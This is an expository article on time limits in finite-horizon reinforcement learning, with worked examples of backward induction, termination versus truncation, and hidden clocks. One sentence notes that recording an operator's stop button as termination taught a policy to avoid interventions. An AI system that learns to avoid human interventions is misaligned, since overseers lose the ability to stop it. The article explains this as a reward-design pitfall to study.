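# Time-aware policies and end-of-episode behaviour in finite-horizon reinforcement learning

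## Episodes, horizons and clocks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. Training usually runs in episodes, in which the agent starts from some initial condition and acts for a number of steps before starting again. Many episodes stop at a preset step, called the time limit, regardless of what the agent has done by then. Control theorists have long known that the best action close to a time limit can differ from the best action far from it. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) found that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked this difference, even when designing popular benchmarks. They call an agent time-aware if its input includes the remaining time,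 and time-unaware if its input leaves out only that.

### The parts of a decision problem

For example, a delivery robot works a ten-step shift in a corridor with a depot at one end and a customer's door at the other. It carries one parcel at a time. In each step it can load a parcel, drive to the other end, hand over a parcel, or wait. The reward is 5 for handing over a parcel, −1 for driving, and 0 for loading or waiting.

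The robot's job is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines such a process by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the situation at one step. The robot has four states, since it can be at the depot or at the door, with or without a parcel. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after the agent acts. If somebody blocks the corridor one time in ten, a drive from the depot reaches the door with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot at the depot with probability 0.1. The calculations below assume that the corridor is always clear.

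A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that affects the future. If only the robot's place and load affect what happens next, the state can leave out how the robot came to be at the door with a parcel. But if the motor overheats after three drives in a row, the designer has to add the motor's temperature to the state. A time limit raises the same difficulty, because whether there is a next step depends on the step number. For this reason, the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for the software library Gymnasium, requires the agent's observations to include some representation of the remaining time whenever the task itself has a fixed end. Without it, situations that differ only in the time look the same to the agent, a problem known as state aliasing.

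A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. "Load, drive, hand over, drive back, repeat" is a stationary policy because it picks actions from the state alone. Over the ten-step shift, it delivers two parcels, at steps 3 and 7, then makes two more drives for a third parcel that it has no time to deliver, for a total of 5. A robot that stays at the customer's door after step 7 avoids those two drives and ends with 7. No policy that depends only on place and load can reach 7, because the robot is at the door without a parcel after both step 3 and step 7, and it has to drive back the first time and stay the second. The better policy is non-stationary, meaning that it picks actions from both the state and the time.

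Those totals of 5 and 7 are returns. A return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, and a value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. With a time limit, the value also depends on the remaining time k, the number of steps left including the current one. Under the always-repeat policy, standing empty-handed at the depot is worth 4 when k is 3, because the robot has just enough time to finish a delivery. When k is 2 it is worth −1, because the robot loads and gets a reward of −1 for driving, but the shift ends before it can deliver.

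When the model of a finite-horizon problem is known, backward induction finds an optimal policy by starting at the last step and working backwards. A learning agent usually has no such model, so it has to estimate values from experience. It could wait until each episode ends and add up the rewards, but many algorithms update sooner by bootstrapping. They add the reward just received to the current estimate for the state just reached, then move the previous state's estimate towards that sum. Suppose the robot's estimated value for being at the door with a parcel is 5 when one step remains. A single drive from the depot to the door, with a reward of −1, is then enough to estimate that being loaded at the depot one step earlier is worth about 4. Bootstrapping is quick, but it makes each estimate depend on the one after it, so the learning code must check whether another state follows.

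### Two ways to add up reward

Researchers define the return in two main ways, which differ in how much of the future they include. In the table, r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ for the next, and so on.

| | Finite horizon | Infinite horizon, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Return | r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … without end |
| Left out | everything after the last step | any fixed end date, and in practice most of the far future |
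| Always-repeat robot, starting at the depot | 5, with k = 10 | about 75, with γ = 0.99 |

The horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Without discounting, an infinite sum of rewards could grow without bound. Chen and colleagues note that a finite sum does not need discounting, although Pardo and colleagues observe that practitioners often keep γ a little below 1 anyway to give more weight to early reward.

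Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows how discounting encourages an agent to reach rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps, 0.84 after 17, about 0.5 after 69, and less than 0.01 after 459. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 steps here. Murphy also interprets the discount as a probability of 1−γ that the interaction ends at the next step, which makes the stopping time random.

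The finite sum does not account for the condition in which the robot leaves things. The policy that earned 7 leaves it parked in a customer's doorway, and the 7 does not include the effort of somebody on the next shift who has to fetch it. The discounted sum does cover the next shift, but it does not treat step 10 as an endpoint, so a robot that maximises it will set out with a parcel at the last step. Discounting also favours early reward whether or not the designer cares about speed. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls this tendency discounting bias and gives it as one reason to prefer a finite horizon when a task has a known endpoint. For work that never stops, another option is the average reward per step, which is 0.75 for the always-repeat robot.

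The choice between these returns defines the task. In a time-limited task, the objective counts only reward up to the time limit. An open-ended task is meant to continue indefinitely, even if training splits it into episodes. Pardo and colleagues illustrated the difference with a small grid containing two goals, one with a reward of 50 and the other 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and every training episode lasts at most three steps from a random start. They trained one agent for the three-step task and gave it the time as an input. It learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay where it was. For the open-ended task, they kept the three-step episodes but changed how the learning rule treated the cut-off, and that agent learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere on the grid. Each policy is optimal for its task, and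 the episodes alone don't show which task the designer intended.

### Three reasons an episode stops

Sometimes the end of the episode is part of the task. If the robot's shift ends at step 10, it can earn no reward after that, so the correct value for what follows is zero.

Designers of open-ended tasks often cut training episodes short so that the agent can start again somewhere else and see more of the environment. Pardo and colleagues built a task with no natural end, in which a ball earns a reward of 1 for pushing a cube to a target, which then moves. They trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tested over 1,000. Because the agent could have kept earning rewards after the cut-off, their learning rule bootstraps from the last state as if the episode had continued. An agent trained this way reached far more targets than one trained on the same short episodes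 with each cut-off treated as a real ending.

The robot example shows how large the error can be. If the robot repeats its rounds forever and γ = 0.99, standing at the door with a parcel is worth about 77. Suppose a cut-off falls just as it arrives there. The target value for the drive from the depot should be −1 + 0.99 × 77, or about 75, but treating the cut-off as a real ending makes it −1. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to continue training runs past the nominal limit until the part of the return that they miss is small enough to ignore. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound in that paper requires about 460 extra steps to bring the missing part below 1.

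An agent can also end an episode itself, by finishing the job or by failing at it, as when a robot drives down a stairwell. The value afterwards is again zero, but unlike the end of a shift, this ending results from the agent's actions, so the agent can learn to avoid it or seek it. In *ReBound* (2026), which concerns agile driving, the standard learning rule counts reward only up to the first collision, so a vehicle that crashes loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. If that later reward would have been negative, the rule gives the vehicle an incentive to crash.

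The opposite mistake is to bootstrap across a true ending. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this first in its list of one-line bugs, because the agent then learns a fictitious value for what comes after the ending. The robot at the bottom of the stairs would keep getting credit for deliveries it can no longer make.

For years the software made these mistakes easy. Versions of OpenAI's Gym library before 0.26 returned a single "done" signal for every kind of stop, and programmers often used it to decide whether to bootstrap. Its successor, Gymnasium, returns separate signals for termination (a real ending) and truncation (a cut-off). Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, explain the difference with a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line is a termination, it does not matter that the car would crash a moment later, because the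 episode has ended. If it is a truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race went on, which is safer but somewhat slower at the finish. Newer libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) return the same two signals. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits but not at true endings as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

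Two signals do not quite cover three kinds of ending, though, because the end of the shift and the fall down the stairs both count as termination. Gymnasium also applies its own step limit to environments by default and reports that limit as truncation. A developer whose task really ends at step 10 therefore has to make the environment report termination at that step and include the time in the agent's observations. Otherwise the learning code will treat the task as open-ended. A human operator's stop button is harder to classify. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) records it as truncation, because recording it as termination taught the policy to avoid interventions even with the added reward set to zero.

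### Whether to show the agent the clock

All this leads to a practical question. Should a designer tell the agent how much time remains?

Pardo and colleagues tested time-awareness on 19 simulated control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. They used PPO, a common learning algorithm, and the only change in the time-aware version was one extra input, the remaining time on a scale from −1 to 1. This version scored clearly higher on several tasks, and its training was more stable. In one task, Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward mainly for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to hop efficiently and then, just before the limit, to throw itself forward and fall, which Pardo and colleagues compare to a photo finish. The agent without the time input never learned to dive.

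The fall improves the robot's score in the experiment because it adds distance, and the episode ends before the impact can affect the score. The higher score and the odd behaviour at the end both come from the agent's ability to tell the last steps apart from the others. An agent with this ability can avoid effort that would not bring reward before the time limit. It can also use up things it will not need again, such as its balance. Pardo and colleagues point out that it may take greater risks as the limit approaches, since later rewards do not count towards its objective.

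Whether the dive is a fault depends on the task. If the robot has to cover as much ground as possible in 300 steps and nothing afterwards matters, diving is the right answer, and hiding the clock makes the agent perform worse. If somebody has to pick the robot up and repair it, the agent is still solving the problem it was given, but the designer left the pickup and repair out of the reward. If the robot should walk indefinitely, the time limit exists only in training, and the agent learns to prepare for an ending that won't occur in actual use.

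An agent can sometimes work out the time even when its observations don't include a clock. If the time limit never changes, an agent with a memory can count its own steps, and elapsed time carries the same information as remaining time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) measures how well language-model agents track time without help, by comparing agents told their total time budget only at the start with agents shown the remaining seconds at every turn.

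## Optimal policies that change as time runs out

The delivery robot's best policy for a ten-step shift is to drive back to the depot after the first delivery but not after the second. Backward induction finds this policy in a few lines of arithmetic and shows exactly when the robot should stop driving back.

### Working back from the last step

Let Vₖ(s) be the largest expected reward that the agent can still collect from state s with k steps left. With no steps left there is nothing to collect, so V₀(s) = 0 for every state. For every larger k,

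Vₖ(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) Vₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, so it gives the expected value of the next state with one fewer step left. The agent takes the available action for which the bracketed expression is largest.

The calculation starts from V₀, which is known, and uses it to find V₁, then V₂, and so on. For the robot, the first few rounds give these values.

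| Steps left (k) | Depot, empty | Depot, loaded | Door, loaded | Door, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

With one step left, only a robot already at the door with a parcel can earn anything. With two steps left, a loaded robot at the depot can drive to the door for a reward of −1 and then hand over the parcel for 5, for a total of 4. Computing each row requires only the row above it.

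The policy change appears in the last column. An empty-handed robot at the door can wait, or it can drive back to the depot for a reward of −1. With three steps left, driving back is worth −1 + V₂(depot, empty) = −1, so the robot should wait. With four steps left, it is worth −1 + V₃(depot, empty) = 3, so the robot should go. In the ten-step shift, the robot finishes its first delivery with seven steps left and its second with three, so it goes back after the first but not the second. Continuing the table for six more rows gives a value of 7 for starting at the depot with ten steps left, which matches the better policy's total reward.

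### Why the policy needs the time but not the history

The central theorem about finite-horizon problems is that, if the numbers of states and actions are finite, some optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it never randomises, and uses only the current state and the remaining time. An agent therefore gains nothing by also taking into account earlier events in the episode or by choosing between actions at random. The method goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the early 1950s, and the theorem is standard in the textbooks of Dimitri Bertsekas and Martin Puterman. As Chen and colleagues state it, the theorem holds even if the rewards and transition probabilities differ from one step to the next.

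The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and the state alone determines which action that is. Suppose the theorem holds with k−1 steps left. With k steps left, any policy collects one reward and then reaches a state from which no continuation earns more than Vₖ₋₁ on average, whatever the agent remembers. So no policy can earn more on average than the largest bracketed value in the recursion, and the agent earns that value by taking the corresponding action and then continuing optimally. Choosing randomly between two actions earns an average of their bracketed values, which can't exceed the larger one.

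The theorem is stronger for an infinite horizon with discounting, where some optimal policy depends only on the state. *Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter that credits this result to David Blackwell (1965), explains the idea with a copying argument. Suppose a policy acts differently after two histories that end in the same state. The future is the same in both cases, so the agent can follow whichever continuation earns more after either history. Repeating this for all histories removes every dependence on the past without lowering the return.

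With a time limit, a continuation can be copied from one history to another only if both have the same length. A robot at the door with three steps left can't use the continuation that suits a robot with seven steps left, because the episode would end before the robot finished it. The agent's policy can therefore ignore the path to the current state, but it has to account for the number of steps taken.

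The same chapter has an example in which every stationary policy is suboptimal. In the starting state, one action gives a reward of 5 and leaves the state unchanged. The other gives 10 but moves the decision maker permanently to a second state, which gives 2 per step. Over ten steps, always taking the 5 yields a total of 50, and taking the 10 immediately yields 28. The best plan takes the 5 nine times and the 10 at the last step, for a total of 55. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state can't do this, because the state is the same at all ten decisions. Randomising doesn't solve the problem, because a stationary policy with some chance of taking the 10 at the last step has the same chance of taking it at each earlier step in the starting state.

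These arguments assume that the objective is an expected sum of rewards. If the objective is only for the total to reach some target, for example, the agent also has to know its total so far. Aversion to variation in the total can make the optimal policy depend on time even when there is no deadline. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study discounted problems of this kind and how their optimal policies eventually become stationary. The policy in such problems changes with time at the beginning, because discounting shrinks later rewards and their variation, whereas with a time limit and a plain sum of rewards it changes near the end.

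### Overtaking in a queue of cars

In the robot's problem, the agent does less as the deadline approaches. Pardo and colleagues designed another problem, Queue of Cars, in which the agent takes more risk as time runs out. A car is in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it up one slot with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves it up one slot with probability 0.8 but causes a collision with probability 0.1. A collision ends the episode. The calculations below assume that the car stays where it is in the remaining tenth of overtaking attempts.

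The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so the value of a position is the probability of getting out in time. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, staying in the queue succeeds with probability 0.5 and overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8, so the car should overtake.

With two steps left, the car should stay in the queue instead of overtaking. If it stays, it gets out on the first step with probability 0.5, and otherwise it has one step left and should overtake, so its chance of getting out is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. If it overtakes on the first step, its chance is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The same calculation gives the values for positions further back.

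| Slots to the exit | Steps left | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | Overtake |
| 1 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.880 | Stay |
| 2 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.640 | Overtake |
| 2 | 3 | 0.770 | 0.784 | Overtake |
| 2 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.838 | Stay |
| 3 | 4 | 0.648 | 0.678 | Overtake |
| 3 | 5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | Stay |

Each entry assumes that the car acts optimally after the present step.

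Compared with staying in the queue, overtaking raises the probability of moving up by 0.3 and lowers the probability of remaining in the same slot by 0.4. Its advantage is therefore 0.3 times the value of the next slot minus 0.4 times the value of the present slot, both taken with one fewer step left. Overtaking is better when the present slot is worth less than three quarters of the next one. Close to the deadline, a car that fails to move up is likely to miss its exit anyway, so the present slot is worth little and the car loses little by risking a crash. With plenty of time left, both slots are worth nearly 1, and the advantage approaches −0.1 because of the 0.1 probability of a collision.

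The table also shows why a policy that depends only on position is not optimal. A car two slots from the exit with three steps left should overtake. If that works, it is one slot from the exit with two steps left and should stay in the queue. But if the first attempt leaves it where it was and the second succeeds, it reaches the same slot with only one step left and should overtake again. A policy that depends only on position takes the same action in both cases. The best such policy always overtakes and succeeds with probability 0.768, compared with 0.784 for the policy that also uses the time left.

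That difference is small, but the problem is also very short. Continuing the recursion back to the start shows that, for a car one to nine slots from the exit, overtaking is the better action when at most 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 steps remain, respectively. The threshold rises by about four steps for every three slots. A car that starts nine slots away with twelve steps left gets out with probability 0.40 if it follows the optimal policy, 0.34 if it always overtakes and 0.07 if it never does. With enough time, a car that never overtakes would be almost certain to get out, while the risk of collision would keep the probability below 0.35 for a car that always overtakes.

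Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents on the nine-slot problem. The agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to adapt optimally to both the time and its distance from the exit. Agents without this input could learn only a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions for each position, and they learned different suboptimal mixtures depending on the random seed.

In some positions, the car can no longer exit in time. When it is two slots away with one step left, both actions are worth zero, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the collision. Its choice then depends on how the program breaks ties or on residual effects of training. For a real driver, missing the exit is much better than crashing, so the designer would have to include that difference in the reward.

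### Treating the time as part of the state

A time-dependent policy becomes stationary if the designer includes the remaining time in the state. Pardo and colleagues describe the result as a stack of copies of the original problem, one for each step. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, and the episode ends after the last one. "At the door with seven steps left" and "at the door with three steps left" are now different states, so a rule that sends the robot back in the first and keeps it at the door in the second depends only on the state. Standard learning algorithms, which look for stationary policies, can then be used without changing their theory.

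In some tasks, an agent can act optimally knowing only the time. If it always starts from the same place and its actions have no random effects, an optimal policy can be a fixed list of actions. The robot in its clear corridor could complete the ten-step shift with its sensors switched off, but the car has to observe whether it has moved up.

Including the remaining time makes the problem much larger. With a limit of 20 steps, a table for the queue needs an entry for each combination of 9 slots, 20 remaining times and 2 actions, which makes 360 entries instead of 18. Backward induction can still solve the problem easily, with 180 comparisons between two actions, even though there are 2¹⁸⁰ deterministic policies. Learning is harder, because the agent has to collect data for every entry. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2021) point out in *Bellman’s Principle of Optimality in Deep Reinforcement Learning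 for Time-Varying Tasks* that an episode visits each combination of state and time at most once. The agent may pass through the same slot in hundreds of episodes but be there with exactly six steps left in only a few of them.

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa warn that the enlarged problem quickly becomes infeasible as the horizon grows. They propose dividing the episode into blocks of time, training a separate agent for each block, and switching agents at the boundaries. Bellman's principle justifies this division because the values at each boundary contain all the information about later blocks that is needed to train the earlier agent. Pardo and colleagues' experiments use a neural network that receives the remaining time as an input, which avoids the need for a table. The network can apply what it learns with 500 steps left to states with 499 left, though it still has to learn from data how the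 values change with time.

Much of this inefficiency comes from ignoring structure that the designer often knows. Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, observed that it is inefficient to treat time as just another part of the state and then apply an infinite-horizon algorithm, because this makes no use of the problem's known structure. The algorithm has to learn how the environment behaves separately for each remaining time, even though in many tasks that behaviour does not change during the episode.

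Suppose a car overtakes with 15 steps left and moves from two slots away to one. An ordinary algorithm uses this experience to update a single entry, the value of overtaking from two slots away with 15 steps left. But if the traffic is the same all day, the same move could just as well have happened with 2, 3 or 4 steps left. The target values for those cases are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, the chances of getting out from one slot away with 1, 2 and 3 steps left. One observed move can therefore update the whole column of the table, which takes more computation but no extra data.

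The method fails if the environment itself changes with time, because experience from one step may not apply to another. If rush hour begins at step 10, for example, the probability of a collision at step 5 can't be used to estimate the probability at step 12. Pardo and colleagues deliberately allowed for rewards and transitions that change with time, and they note that this generality prevents an algorithm from updating its estimates for several time steps at once.

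Harada also tracked time explicitly to handle actions of random length. If a drive sometimes takes one step and sometimes three, the learning rule can subtract the actual duration from the remaining time before looking up the next value.

### When the deadline is too far away to matter

The optimal policy usually depends on the time left only near the end of an episode, so an agent with a thousand steps left rarely needs to act differently from one with 999. The empty-handed robot at the door should wait if it has one, two or three steps left, but with four or more, driving back is always an optimal choice. In the nine-slot queue, staying put is the better first action with 13 or more steps left.

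Discounting makes it possible to calculate how long that stretch can be. With a discount factor γ, the recursion multiplies Vₖ₋₁ by γ before adding it to the reward. If no reward exceeds Rmax in absolute value, a plan that covers only k steps leaves out rewards worth at most γᵏRmax + γᵏ⁺¹Rmax + … = γᵏRmax/(1−γ). The value of any first action over k steps therefore differs from its infinite-horizon value by at most this much.

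In the worst case, a short horizon lowers the value of the best infinite-horizon first action by the full bound and raises the value of the second best by the same amount. Their order therefore can't change once twice the bound is smaller than the gap between them. With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and a gap of 0.5, this requires 20 × 0.9ᵏ < 0.5, which first holds at k = 36, so the agent can ignore the deadline when at least 36 steps are left. If no reward is negative, cutting off the future can only lower a value, so the factor of two drops out and 29 steps are enough. With γ = 0.99 and the same gap, the original condition needs 597 steps, more than half of a typical 1,000-step episode.

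Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that in the discounted case, when the horizon is long enough, any optimal first decision is also optimal for the infinite horizon. He also gave an upper bound on the horizon length needed. Economists had already compared a similar effect in planning to a turnpike, or toll road, because long journeys to different destinations share the same road for most of the way and differ only near the end.

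Turnpike results also reduce computation. Tseng (1990), in *Solving H-Horizon, Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log(H)*, considered H-step problems whose rewards and transitions don't change over time. For the discounted case, he gave an approximate algorithm whose running time grows with the logarithm of H, and an exact one that requires an additional stability assumption. Doubling the horizon then adds a fixed amount of work, whereas it doubles the running time of ordinary backward induction.

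The simple bound uses the gap between the two best actions, which the designer knows only after solving the infinite-horizon problem or estimating the gap some other way. The bound can also be far too conservative. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* explains that total values generally converge at a rate set by the discount factor, but that policies settle at a rate that depends on relative values, the differences in value between states. If the robot's rewards are not discounted, the total value of standing at the door grows without limit as the shift gets longer. But the decision to drive back depends only on how much better it is to be at the depot, and that difference stays within narrow limits.

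*Turnpikes in finite Markov decision processes and random walk* (Piunovskiy, 2023) proves a turnpike theorem for the undiscounted model, so the first action can sometimes settle without discounting. But some undiscounted problems have no sufficient horizon. For example, a robot might have to commit to one of two endless rounds. The left round pays 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and the right round pays 1, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The left round is ahead by 1 after any even number of steps, and the right round is ahead by 1 after any odd number. The best choice therefore keeps alternating as the horizon grows, however long it already is.

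With discounting, the right round is better over an infinite horizon for every γ below 1, and the optimal first action stops changing once the horizon is long enough. At γ = 0.9 this happens at 29 steps, while the general bound, with a largest reward of 2, gives 63. Below 29 steps, the optimal first action alternates with every added step. It is correct for the infinite horizon at k = 1, wrong at k = 2, and correct again at k = 3, so a correct first action at one horizon does not show that longer horizons will give the same one.

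At γ = 0.99 the settling point moves to 527 steps, and at 0.999 to 7,597. The two rounds become almost equally good as γ approaches 1, so a very long horizon is needed to tell them apart. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that this difficulty is common. The sufficient horizon is finite for any fixed discount factor, but in all but some exceptional problems it grows without limit near certain discount factors. If the first reward on the right round were 18/19 instead of 1, 0.9 would be one of these discount factors. Both rounds are optimal at 0.9, but just below it only the right round is, by a margin so small that planning over a short horizon can fail to detect it. A designer who estimates γ and picks a planning length to match can therefore end up with a horizon that is much too short, even if the estimate is nearly correct.

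## When the remaining time is hidden from the agent

Backward induction computes a separate value for each remaining time, but a time-unaware agent can't learn these values separately. An empty-handed robot at the customer's door receives the same input with seven steps left as with three, so it has to learn one value and one action for both cases.

Researchers describe a task in which the remaining time is hidden as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation instead of the full state, and several states can produce the same observation. Here the full state consists of the agent's situation and the remaining time, but the agent observes only its situation. A time limit can therefore make a fully observable task partially observable, even if every sensor works perfectly.

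State aliasing can mislead even a learner that averages its experience correctly. Under the always-repeat policy, the robot is empty-handed at the door twice in a ten-step shift. From then on it collects 1 if seven steps remain and −2 if three remain, so the average of −0.5 is wrong both times. When the robot tries waiting one step before driving back, it collects 2 or −1 instead, which averages 0.5, so it switches to waiting. But after waiting it is still empty-handed at the door, so it keeps waiting until the shift ends, and its total falls from 5 to 4. This can't happen in a fully observable problem, where switching to an action with a higher value under the current policy never lowers the expected return.

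### Why a fixed stop looks random

To a time-unaware agent, the same action in the same situation sometimes ends the episode and sometimes doesn't. Nothing in its input explains the difference, so it can only treat the ending as random.

The apparent probability that an episode will end in a given state depends on what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its starting state for all T steps of an episode. The episode ends on one of its T visits to that state, so the probability of ending there appears to be 1/T. If the agent always moves away instead, it never sees an episode end there, and the probability appears to be zero.

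Which action seems to end the robot's shift also depends on its policy. Under the always-repeat policy, the robot drives away from the depot with a parcel three times per shift, and the shift ends during the third drive. Driving off with a parcel therefore seems to end the shift one time in three, and no other action seems to end it. If the robot instead makes one delivery and then waits at the door, it waits for seven steps, and the shift ends during the last one. Waiting at the door then seems to end the shift one time in seven, and driving no longer seems to end it at all.

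When the clock is hidden, the apparent probability of stopping depends on the policy, so a new policy changes the statistics that the designer used to choose it. If episodes really did stop at random, with the same probability at every step, the designer could estimate that probability once and use it for any policy. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes the same circularity between policy and statistics for partially observable tasks in general. It also discusses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by bootstrapping from the best action in the next state. Q-learning copes well with small departures from the Markov property, but in some simple partially observable environments it oscillates without settling.

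### Jumping at the last moment

An agent that can't observe the remaining time cannot do some tasks well, however much it trains. Pardo and colleagues' smallest example, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives −1. The episode ends after T steps.

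A time-aware agent stays for T−1 steps and jumps on the last one, earning a total of 1. An agent that sees only "A" cannot tell which step is the last. Pardo and colleagues conclude that, for T above 1, the best it can do is stay and earn 0.

That conclusion holds for deterministic policies but not quite for policies that randomise. Suppose T = 2 and the agent jumps with probability p whenever it is in A. Jumping at the first step earns 1 − 1 = 0. Jumping at the second earns 1, and this happens with probability (1−p)p. The expected total is therefore p(1−p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 1/2, whereas always staying and always jumping both earn 0.

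With T = 3, a jump at the first, second or third step earns −1, 0 or 1. If the agent jumps with probability p at each step while in A, its expected total is −p + p(1−p)², which is negative for every p above zero, so staying is best. In an episode of length T, a jump at a uniformly random step would earn (3−T)/2 on average, which is 0.5 at T = 2, 0 at T = 3 and −0.5 at T = 4. When a memoryless agent jumps, it earns less than this on average, because it is less likely to still be in A at each later step and so tends to jump earlier. Staying is therefore best for every T from 3 onwards, and hiding the clock lowers the best expected total by 1. At T = 2 it lowers it by 0.75.

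Randomising helps because it spreads the agent's choices over steps that it can't tell apart. The general result dates from 1994, when Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves it where it is. The rewarded action differs between the states. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that can see the state earns a discounted total of 10. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns at best 1 and then −1 forever, for a discounted total of −8. Choosing each action with equal probability earns 0 on average.

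Alternating between the two actions earns at least 8, because the agent makes at most one mistake and then collects 1 at every step. The agent still can't see the state, so it needs to know whether the step number is odd or even to choose its next action. Singh and colleagues note that such a policy requires a memory of elapsed time. A clock can therefore help an agent even when the missing information isn't about time.

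The best amount of randomness depends on the problem. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) gives a three-state example in which the agent observes nothing and the best fixed policy takes one of the two actions with a probability of about 0.39. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Allowing memory does not make the general problem easier, since finding an optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems thought to be at least as hard (*Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, 2025). A hidden time limit is unusually easy to handle only because the designer knows the remaining time and can add it to the agent's input.

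### Value that leaks from goals out of reach

Hiding the remaining time stops the agent from learning the right policy in both the Last Moment problem, where it can't represent that policy, and the Two-Goal Gridworld, where it can.

This is the small grid from the first section, with goals worth 50 and 20, a reward of −1 for each move and episodes of at most three steps. The best policy, "go if a goal is within three moves, otherwise stay", does not depend on the remaining time. Moves are deterministic, so an agent that starts two moves from a goal always has enough time to reach it, and an agent that starts four moves away stays where it is.

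Pardo and colleagues trained a time-unaware agent with Q-learning and γ = 0.99. A cell next to the larger goal gets the value −1 + 50 = 49. From any cell further away, they reason, the agent has one, two or three steps left. A third of the time its move is therefore the last one and earns only −1. The other two thirds of the time, the learning rule adds the discounted estimate for the next cell. The learned value of a cell is then

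v = −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring cell)

Starting from 49, this gives 31.3 at two moves, 19.7 at three and 12.0 at four. The table compares these estimates with what the agent would actually collect by heading for the larger goal.

| Moves to the goal | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left | Average | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
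| 2 | −1 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 3 | −1 | −2.0 | 46.0 | 14.3 | 19.7 |
| 4 | −1 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | 12.0 |

The estimate at two moves matches the average, but at three moves it is too high. If the agent is three moves away with two steps left, one move takes it to two moves away with one step left, where going on is worth −1. But the estimate stored for that cell is 31.3, because it also includes visits with more time left. The learning rule uses this figure to update the estimate at three moves, and the error grows with distance. At four moves the agent expects 12 from a goal it can't reach, so it sets off and loses 3 when it could have stayed and lost nothing.

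Pardo and colleagues found that their agent always tried for the closest goal, even without enough time to reach it. Their formula implies that the agent could do worse than this. In a cell four moves from the goal worth 50 and two moves from the goal worth 20, the formula gives 12.0 for the first goal and 11.5 for the second, so the agent would head for the first even when it only had time to reach the second.

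The leak comes from bootstrapping. Monte Carlo methods learn from the complete return of each episode, so they estimate the "Average" column. No three-step episode that starts four moves away includes the 50, so the estimate there is −2, and the agent learns to stay. Singh and colleagues had described the same weakness in one-step bootstrapping. In their example, two situations lead to states that look identical, but only one of the situations reliably leads on to a reward of 2. A one-step rule gives both situations the same value because it bootstraps from the same observation in each case, while a Monte Carlo method can give them different values.

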